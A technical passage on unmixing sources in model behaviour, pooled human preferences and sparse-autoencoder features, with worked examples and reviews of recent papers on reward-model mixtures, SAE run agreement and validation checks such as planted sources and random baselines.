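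A principal component can be a useful axis without matching any single source. The first component is the direction in which the examples vary most, and each later one must be perpendicular to those before it. Suppose two sources have unit-length directions w₁ and w₂ with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and their weights vary independently with equal variance. The first component is then proportional to w₁ + w₂ and accounts for 75% of the variance, while the second is proportional to w₁ − w₂, so each component mixes the two sources. The components also depend on the choice of examples, so adding 200 similar examples to the list would probably change the first component.

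Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models, because the first component might not correspond to the Assistant in them. But the end of that axis opposite the Assistant is an average of hundreds of roles. When they steered models away from the Assistant, Llama 3.3 70B took on human and non-human identities about equally often, Gemma 2 27B took on non-human ones more often, and Qwen 3 32B often invented a human life for itself. We would expect this if that end is a mixture.

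### Looking for strategies without labels

Role prompts still require a list of roles. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, try to separate a model's ways of solving problems without labels or contrast pairs. They write the probability of a response y to a problem x as

p(y | x) = ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz,

where z is a hidden strategy. The router r gives the mixing weights, and the generator g gives the model's responses under each strategy. This is the law of averaged probabilities, except that each source's behaviour can depend on the problem.

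That freedom makes it even harder to get a unique answer. g can fit perfectly without using z, by reproducing the original model for every z. Training starts close to this solution because g begins as a copy of the model, and standard methods tend to stay near it. Other perfect fits use z for differences in wording.

Altabaa and Lafferty therefore give more weight to tokens to which the original model gave a low probability, on the theory that choices of strategy happen there. The weight grows with the token's surprisal, −log p. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 99% has a surprisal of 0.01, so if weights are proportional to surprisal, the first counts 69 times as much.

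They tested this on six kinds of problem, such as sorting a list and finding a path through a grid, each with several known solution methods. They first trained language models to use a mixture of these methods, then factorised the models' responses without the labels. They then drew a value of z for one problem, reused it on a related one, and checked whether both solutions followed the same method. Values of z carried over between problems with the new weighting but not with standard training. Giving more weight to predictable tokens instead made the results worse.

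The test favoured the methods in some ways. The researchers had themselves trained the strategies into the models. For each method, they reported the run that best matched the true strategies, which a developer without labels could not identify. The meaning of z also depended on the task, so the same region could represent one strategy in sorting and an unrelated one in path finding.

Altabaa and Lafferty prove that an idealised version of their objective recovers the true strategies if those strategies score better than every substantially different answer. They have not shown that real training meets this condition, and they leave open whether the method works on open-ended problems. In ordinary conversation, topic and word choice also make tokens hard to predict, so the objective might separate writing styles instead of flattery and caution.

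## Separating preferences pooled from many people

A chatbot's tendencies come partly from the people who judged its answers during training. If some of them like flattery and others dislike it, the training signal mixes both preferences, and a developer may want to know which standards went into it.

### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score, r, and developers train chatbots to produce answers with high scores. To train the reward model, they show people a prompt with two answers and record which one each person prefers. The Bradley–Terry model links these choices to the scores:

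P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 2, for example, means that people choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This assumes that everyone shares the same scores. If there are K groups of people, and group k has scores r_k and makes up a share π_k of the population, the choices follow a mixture of K Bradley–Terry models:

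P(A chosen over B) = Σ_k π_k σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)).

A single Bradley–Terry model usually cannot fit pooled preferences, because pooling averages people's probabilities, while the model's score differences are log-odds. Suppose half the people score three answers 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The population then prefers the first answer to the second 69% of the time, and the second to the third equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched both figures would predict that the population prefers the first answer to the third 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

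*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that a single model trained on unlimited choices pooled from many people ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for groups of respondents on 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that a different mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 of the questions.

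The Borda count also gives little weight to strong preferences. In one of their examples, 90% of people score an answer 0.5 higher than the alternative, while the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 lower. The population still chooses it 56% of the time, so the reward model gives it the higher score, although its average score is 0.6 lower than the alternative's.

### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

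Suppose one group gives flattering, plain and blunt answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and another group gives them −2, 0 and 2. A third group is indifferent and gives every answer 0.

| Who chooses | Flattering over plain | Plain over blunt | Flattering over blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery group | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| Bluntness group | 12% | 12% | 2% |
| Equal numbers of both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
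| Indifferent group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two opposed groups together produce the same choice frequencies as the indifferent group. Collecting more choices would only make the 50% estimate more precise. Comparing other answers would not help either if the groups also gave them opposite scores, because σ(z) and σ(−z) sum to one and so average to 50%.

In the notation X = WH, each person could be a column of X, with one row for each comparison. If each person belonged to only one group, every column would be a pure example of that group. But if the data contain one choice per person and no names, the developer sees only the average of all the columns, which is a single mixture. This adds to the general ambiguity of WH.

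The choices don't determine even the average score. In the earlier example, people chose the answer 56% of the time although the average score favoured the alternative. A population in which everyone prefers the answer by 0.24 would also choose it 56% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with the scores. If the amount of data a method needs may depend only on the average scores, it cannot use anonymous choices to rank answers by average score more reliably than chance. In one proof, they multiply everyone's scores by γ and add indifferent people until the original people make up only 1/γ of the population. The average scores stay the same, but the choices approach coin flips as γ grows. If everyone initially prefers A by 0.5, they choose it 62% of the time. This falls to 55% for γ = 10 and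 50.5% for γ = 100. The choices approach the same coin flips whatever the true ranking is, so no method can reliably recover that ranking from them.

These averages treat Bradley–Terry scores as a measure of how strongly people feel, although the choices only show how consistently they choose.

### What disagreement can mean

A 50/50 split can arise without groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) also considers people who would rather not choose, because they find the answers equally good or cannot compare them. If the interface forces these people to pick one, the paper's model treats their choice as a fair coin toss.

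Suppose a choice of A counts as +1, a choice of B as −1 and a non-answer as 0. Three quantities then describe a comparison:

- μ is the average response.
- τ is the variance between people's own average responses, which measures persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of non-answers.

Anonymous forced choices determine μ, because people choose A with probability (1 + μ)/2. They leave τ and α free to take any non-negative values with

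α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

When μ is zero, a developer cannot tell from anonymous choices whether everyone is wavering between the answers (τ = 0, α = 0), the population consists of two fixed camps (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). The developer might respond differently to each, by collecting more labels in the first case, training separate reward models in the second, and rewriting the question in the third.

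### Repeats, ties and rankings

If the same person answers the same comparison twice, the covariance between the two answers equals τ. τ is also twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. When the flattery and bluntness groups compare flattering with plain answers, two random people disagree 50% of the time, but one person gives two different answers only 21% of the time. In the indifferent group, both figures are 50%. This method assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on their first, so people who remember and repeat their earlier choice would make the disagreement look more persistent than it is.

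Two answers per person can reveal persistent disagreement, but not how large the groups are or how often each chooses flattery. If 40% of people chose flattery 97% of the time and 60% chose it 19% of the time, μ and τ would be the same as for the two equal groups. The developer needs more choices from each person to distinguish these cases. Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement may also come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values.

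Letting people abstain reveals α directly. In tests on synthetic data, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably distinguish noise, persistent disagreement and non-answers only by combining single choices, repeats and abstentions. They used 512 single choices per comparison and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds. Their theorem requires far more data, about 36,000 single choices and 9,000 repeated pairs, to guarantee the right answer for one comparison with 95% probability in that setting.

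Rankings also link several choices to one person. Suppose people rank the three answers by picking a favourite and then a second choice, each time with probabilities proportional to e^r. If the flattery and bluntness groups were equal in size, about 38% of people would give the order flattering, plain, blunt, and the same share would give the reverse. If everyone were indifferent, 17% would give each of the six orders. Saravanan and colleagues cite work by Chidambaram and others in which rankings or three-way responses can restore identifiability that two-way choices lack.

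Pooled preferences can sometimes be separated without knowing who gave each answer, if the answers contain enough information. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) ask two people when they would be indifferent between two options. For example, they ask what price would make a car with a 400 km range as attractive as a €30,000 car with a 200 km range. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, with no indication of who gave which. Auriau and colleagues prove that the answers to a finite series of such questions determine both people's value functions. However, both people must answer every question without error, and the analyst must know where the slopes of these functions can change.

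A developer who knows the groups can instead ask one member of each group to label every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that the unanimous labels follow a Bradley–Terry model whose score difference is the groups' average difference times the number of groups. They tested this with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training a reward model on unanimous labels raised its agreement with the true average ranking from 89.6% to 93.9%. This method recovers the average but not each group's scores, and it discards every comparison on which the groups disagree.

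### Using the prompt as context

Context can help if it changes each group's share. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a mixture of K Bradley–Terry models whose mixture weights depend on the prompt. Each component is a separate scoring layer, or head, on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, and a small router network computes the mixture weights.

Shen and colleagues built the mixtures in their main tests from different criteria, not from different people. The RPR dataset has comparisons of answers on nine criteria, such as clarity and humour, and HelpSteer2 has ratings on five, such as correctness and verbosity. They turned these judgements into separate choices for each criterion, then pooled the choices without criterion labels. This gave 5,800 training pairs for RPR, with K = 10, and 23,500 for HelpSteer2, with K = 5.

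After this training, they gave the router a description of the relevant criterion and 50 labelled choices per criterion. The table shows the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over the criteria:

| Method | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 65.9 | 76.3 |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| MiCRo | 82.2 | 78.3 |
| ARMO, trained with criterion labels | 84.0 | 71.1 |

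Picking the best head for each criterion raised the averages to 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2. But the picks were based on the test results, which favours methods with many heads.

The RPR heads did not each correspond to a single criterion either. Six of the ten did well on linguistic creativity and badly on clarity, while three did the opposite. One of those three scored 100% on clarity, 95% on scientific rigour and 28% on linguistic creativity. The heads may therefore reflect a broad contrast between precise and creative writing, with several on each side.

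Shen and colleagues do not prove that their components are unique. They prove a lower bound on the error of a single Bradley–Terry model, but the proof applies to any prediction made without knowing which group is choosing, including the true mixture's. The bound therefore shows the value of knowing the group, not that a mixture predicts anonymous choices better than a single model.

### Separate weights for each person

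Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use data that record who made each choice. They write person u's score for an answer as

r_u = eᵀVw_u,

where e is the answer's activation in a pretrained reward model. The K columns of V are basis rewards shared by everyone, and w_u holds the person's weights. V therefore plays the role of W, and w_u is a column of H.

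An earlier method, LoRe, requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Reward Basis Decomposition drops this requirement and splits the weights into a shared part and a personal part, w_u = w̄ + δ_u. A person can then have a negative weight on something that others like. But the general ambiguity of WH also applies in full, so different basis rewards can give everyone the same overall rewards.

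For example, suppose v₁ rewards warmth and v₂ rewards accuracy, and two people have weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). The basis rewards v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ reproduce both people's preferences with weights (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, −0.3). The simplex requirement would exclude these new weights. Without that requirement, the data can still determine each person's overall reward and the space these rewards span, but not the individual basis rewards. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the shared direction Vw̄ and the personal directions Vw_u.

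However, the simplex requirement alone does not identify the basis rewards, because a larger simplex could also contain everyone's rewards. The analyst also needs an assumption, such as that some people care only about warmth and others only about accuracy.

Negative weights can reduce the number of basis rewards needed to represent opposed preferences. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 synthetic users with known, often opposed preferences. With one basis reward (K = 1), Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative weights, predicted 89% of held-out choices correctly, while LoRe was at chance (51%) because it had to give every user the same reward. With K = 2, LoRe also reached 89% because it could use two opposite basis rewards.

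On real data, the personal weights did not measurably improve accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 choices each, and tried values of K from 1 to 20. The method was about 67% accurate, compared with 64% for the original reward model, but setting every δ_u to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new people, personal weights learned from five choices made predictions slightly worse. The researchers also found no reliable benefit for 1,029 people in PRISM, a dataset with far fewer choices per person.

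LoRe's accuracy fell to about 61% on Community Alignment. It fitted 99.5% of its training choices, so Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting rather than to the simplex requirement. They also found that LoRe's released code formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left chosen answers as plain text. The model could predict choices from the brackets alone. Correcting the formatting lowered its held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

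Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed preferences in the PRISM activations to check whether their method could have missed personal preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong split even with few choices per person. Real differences between people may be weaker than the planted ones, or the activations may represent them in a form that a linear score cannot capture.

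## Checking that the recovered sources are real

Every unmixing method needs checks like Eldagla and colleagues' check with planted preferences, because a developer without clean references has nothing to compare the recovered sources with. The developer can reasonably start with the checks that take the least work. Measuring the fit on held-out data and the agreement between runs requires only the data already collected. Planted sources and random baselines take more computing. Predicting new mixtures and intervening on one source at a time require new experiments on the model.

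### Fit on held-out data

Predicting held-out data from WH can rule out sources that merely fit noise, but only if that data is truly separate from the training data. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on activations from networks that solve physics equations. They recorded the activations at 20,000 points in space and time and held out a random 20%. Activations in these networks change smoothly, so almost every held-out point has close neighbours in the training data, and a good score is weak evidence of performance in new situations. Tokens from the same conversation raise the same problem, so a developer should hold out whole conversations.

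A low error, even on held-out data, is weak evidence that the recovered sources are real. Sources that are blends of the true ones can reproduce every mixture equally well, including mixtures outside the fitted data. A method can also miss a rare source with almost no increase in total error.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can explain most of the variance in its data while recovering almost none of the true sources. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all sources were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them found a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth type, the top-k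 SAE, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some sources were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The artificial data contained no noise, so the true sources would have explained 100% of the variance. The 71% figure alone was therefore a sign that the recovered sources might be wrong. For real activations, nobody knows the highest achievable figure.

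### Matching the sources of two runs

Agreement between runs can rule out sources that depend on the random start. Two runs return their sources in different orders, so the developer has to match them first. Suppose run A and run B each return three directions, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

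Matching each A direction to its nearest B direction gives an average cosine of 0.90, but it matches both A1 and A2 to B1 and leaves B2 unmatched. Optimal assignment matches every direction to exactly one other and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average of 0.87. Pairing the closest directions first would leave A2 with B2 and lower the average to 0.72. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

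How high a cosine should be depends on the data. In the three-tendency case, the smaller rival triangle has a corner at (0.75, 0.19, 0.24) in place of flattery, and that corner's cosine with true flattery is 0.99. If the developer first subtracts the average of the three sources, the cosine rises to 1, because the triangles have the same centre and orientation and cosines don't depend on size. For rates, the developer should therefore also report the distance between matched sources, which is 0.18 here.

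For activations, the developer needs to know what agreement score to expect by chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has a cosine of about 0.14. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every agreement score with the score of random dictionaries. In some runs with limited compute, the reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of this random baseline.

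### How far SAE runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched features between SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

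By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. The shared fraction fell as SAEs got larger and rose with longer training.

A feature that appears in only one SAE training run can still be easy to interpret. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its similarity to the matched feature in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

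In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated what the unstable features are. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the criterion ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries were smaller.

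The unstable features had less influence on the model. They were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing them still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable features also responded more often to fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

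As a group, however, the unstable features occupied a similar region of activation space in every run. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features also approximated those of another well. This region is large, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a direction's squared length on average, so only overlap above that level is evidence of shared structure.

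A small simulation shows how directions can vary while their subspace stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 sources in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each example had eight active sources. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, and the uniqueness theorem covers only examples with one active source.

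Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. But if two runs agree on a subspace and disagree on the directions in it, a developer can study or remove the whole subspace without identifying separate sources inside it. More training may not remove the instability, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Agreement that comes from a shared start

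Runs can also agree because they started from the same point. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed making SAEs more stable across runs by requiring their directions to be weighted averages of real activations. On DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.93 with a slightly relaxed version of this method and 0.54 with an ordinary top-k SAE, and the two fitted the data about equally well. Fel and colleagues attributed the higher agreement to the constraint.

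The method first groups the activations into clusters, then builds each direction as a weighted average of the cluster centres. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts out equal to one of the centres, so runs that use the same centres begin with identical dictionaries.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the starting point. It measured instability as one minus the average cosine similarity between matched directions, so zero means the dictionaries are identical.

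| | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary SAE, same shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Giving ordinary SAEs the same starting point was enough to make them agree, and adding the constraint reduced their agreement. The archetypal SAE also fit worst on both models.

The researchers then gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia. The average cosine distance from a direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, and for ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17. A fall like this is evidence that training on the data moves different runs towards the same answer, but agreement at the end of training is not evidence of this if the runs were close together from the start.

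Brzozowski and Chung also point out a problem with the cosines when activations lie far from zero, because all the cluster centres then point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine between two centres was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia, and subtracting the mean activation reduced both to about zero. The archetypal paper states that its data were standardised, which would solve this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

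Their own tests cover only images of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, mostly with default settings, so the constraint might help elsewhere. The case against the original stability claim is still strong, because the original comparison gave a common starting dictionary only to the archetypal runs.

Shared random seeds can have the same effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. They suspect this is why an earlier report found closely matching features in neighbouring layers.

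Another remedy is to require the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report that this improved agreement between runs on two small models. In ordinary SAEs, this inner product correlated at 0.65 with a measure of whether another SAE rediscovers the feature, so a developer can use it to flag doubtful features after a single run.

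### Planting known sources

Runs can agree even if they all make the same error. To detect such errors, the developer can apply the whole analysis to mixtures of known sources.

Fel and colleagues did this with images, using twelve sets of 2,000 collages that each showed four objects from a collection of 9 to 20. They factorised a network's activations on the collages, then tested whether the weight of a single source could show if a given object was present. Archetypal SAEs were right about 95% to 96% of the time, and top-k SAEs 81% to 83%. Always answering "absent" would score 56% with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the top-k SAEs' scores may overstate what they learned. The comparison also didn't include a top-k SAE with the archetypal initialisation, so the archetypal SAEs' advantage could again come from their initialisation.

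For behaviour, a planted test could work as follows.

1. Create the tendencies. Write one system prompt that makes the model flattering, one that makes it cautious and one that makes it doubtful, or fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each. Measure the rates of each tendency over many runs and set them aside.
2. Choose shares for a few dozen artificial contexts, such as 50% flattery, 30% caution and 20% doubt. On each run, draw one of the prompts at random according to these shares, and record the test results.
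3. Hide the pure cases. Discard any context in which one tendency exceeds, say, 70%, and give the analyst only X, without the shares or the number of tendencies.
4. Run exactly the analysis planned for the real data, including the rule for choosing among several runs.
5. Match the recovered sources to the true ones by optimal assignment. Report the average distance between them and the average error in the mixing weights.

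The last step matters because a method can fit the data perfectly and still recover the wrong sources. The minimum-volume method fits the six contexts with 60/40 mixtures perfectly, but its sources are on average about 0.48 away from the true ones, roughly half the distance between flattery and caution. With 70/30 mixtures and no noise, the distance would be zero. The developer can find out where the method begins to fail by repeating the test with purer or more mixed contexts, fewer runs and more similar tendencies.

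Step 4 prevents the developer from reporting only the runs that best match the truth, as Altabaa and Lafferty did.

Drawing one prompt per run also guarantees that the sources' probabilities average, which may not be true of real tendencies. The developer can test the case where they don't average by putting two instructions in one prompt, although the true shares are then uncertain. If the method fails on these easy cases, there is good reason not to trust it on harder ones, but passing shows only that it can recover sources like the planted ones.

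### Comparing with random baselines

A random baseline shows how much of a score comes from the test itself. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder's directions at random values, and the second did the same for the encoder. The third let the decoder's directions move only while each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The table gives results for one type of SAE with 73,728 directions, about 160 of them active per token.

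| | Explained variance | Classification, one direction | Classification, five directions | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The classification columns show how accurately a simple classifier recognises a category of text from the best one or five directions, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing the SAE's weights can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. In a further test of automated descriptions, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the version near its random start scored 0.88.

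Korznikov and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs. The baseline that comes closest differs by measure, and none matches trained SAEs on all of them. Across all their settings, full training gave significantly better results in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of classification with one direction, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing.

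The baselines are also less random than they sound. The fixed decoder's directions in the table are drawn to match the covariance of real activations. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true source perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But when the researchers required a cosine of 0.95, which limits the cosine with such a source to 0.31, the baseline still scored 0.681 on causal editing. Their warning about the tests therefore holds, even if trained SAEs do learn something.

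These tests are easy to pass partly because they involve a search. The classification test picks the best of 73,728 directions for each category, and the editing test trains a mask to choose which weights to change. A developer should give the baseline the same number of sources and the same search, and count only the difference in scores.

Shuffled data can serve as another baseline. Patil and colleagues compared the activity of 512 SAE directions with physical quantities, such as the steepness of a wave. For each quantity, they shuffled the values 500 times and recorded the highest correlation that any direction reached by chance. Using the highest correlation accounts for having searched all 512 directions. But shuffling single points destroys the smoothness of the quantity, which makes the baseline too easy to beat. In conversation data, the developer should shuffle whole conversations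 rather than single tokens.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared between runs, but automated descriptions of those features could still score highly. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a source reflects something the network has learned.

### Predicting new mixtures

Sources that pass these checks should also predict the model's behaviour in contexts the developer has not yet tried. True and blended sources give the same predictions in most of these contexts, so the useful ones to test are those that one of the rival sets of sources rules out.

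Under the smaller rival triangle in the three-tendency case, the model can agree with at most 75% of false claims. The developer could look for a situation that should bring out more flattery, such as one where the user clearly wants approval. If the behaviour there is 90% flattery, 5% caution and 5% doubt, the model will agree with 82.5% of false claims. Over 400 runs the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, so this result would rule out the smaller triangle.

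The test with praise for a blank page can exclude the larger rival triangle, which no new context can do. The triangle's corners for caution and doubt contain −5% flattery, so their praise rate would have to be −0.05 × 0.6 = −0.03, which is impossible. The developer would need enough runs to reduce the sampling error well below 0.03.

In both cases, the developer should write down the prediction before collecting the data. Otherwise, it is too easy to refit the sources and call the result a success.

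### Changing one source at a time

An intervention can rule out a source that accompanies a behaviour without affecting it. Suppose the developer removes flattery from the medical questions, and caution and doubt replace it in their existing ratio of 3 to 2. The rates for agreement, refusal and hedging should change from (0.53, 0.35, 0.27) to (0.16, 0.60, 0.34). Under the smaller rival triangle, they should change to (0.24, 0.56, 0.31) instead, and no mixture in that triangle has an agreement rate below 0.19.

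With activations, the developer can subtract a source's contribution directly:

x_new = x − α h_k w_k,

where α = 1 removes the source and smaller values weaken it. Patil and colleagues applied this formula to the network's original activation. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction would also have introduced the reconstruction error into the output. The effects of the directions they chose were 1.2 to 4.2 times as concentrated in space as those of principal or independent components. For structured physical quantities, the effects were also more localised than those of matched random directions. The networks had only 128 units per layer and each solved a single equation, so language models may behave differently.

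After each intervention, the developer should run every behaviour test, including those whose results should not change. The developer also needs to test random directions of the same length for comparison, because any large enough change can disrupt a model. The starting rates should leave room for both increases and decreases.

A direction with a selective effect can still contain more than one source, as in the two-source account of sycophantic and genuine agreement. If an intervention also changes results on the other tests, the developer can compare those changes with the columns of W to identify the other source.

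### From symptoms to next steps

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error is much higher on held-out data than on fitted data | K is too large, or there are too few examples | Reduce K or collect more examples |
| The fit misses in the same direction in many contexts | Wrong mixing law, missing source or misplaced corners | Test whether contributions add, try a larger K, and allow sources outside the data |
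| Runs end with different errors | Some runs stopped early or at a poor solution | Train longer, use more starts and keep the best run |
| Runs end with the same error but different sources | Several answers fit the data | Compare subspaces, and add purer contexts or tests that some tendencies never trigger |
| Runs agree from the first step of training | Shared start or shared seed | Repeat with independent starts and track the distance during training |
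| Runs agree, but the planted test fails | The method's assumption is false for these mixtures | Collect purer contexts or use a method with another assumption |
| A random baseline scores almost as well | The test is too easy or allows too much searching | Fix the choice of source in advance and use a harder test |
| A source is inactive in obvious cases of its behaviour | A narrower source has absorbed it | Inspect the sources active in those cases, and unmix differences between contrast pairs |
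| Changing one source shifts several behaviours | Blended source, shared neurons or too strong an intervention | Compare with random directions, reduce the strength, and look for contexts where the behaviours separate |
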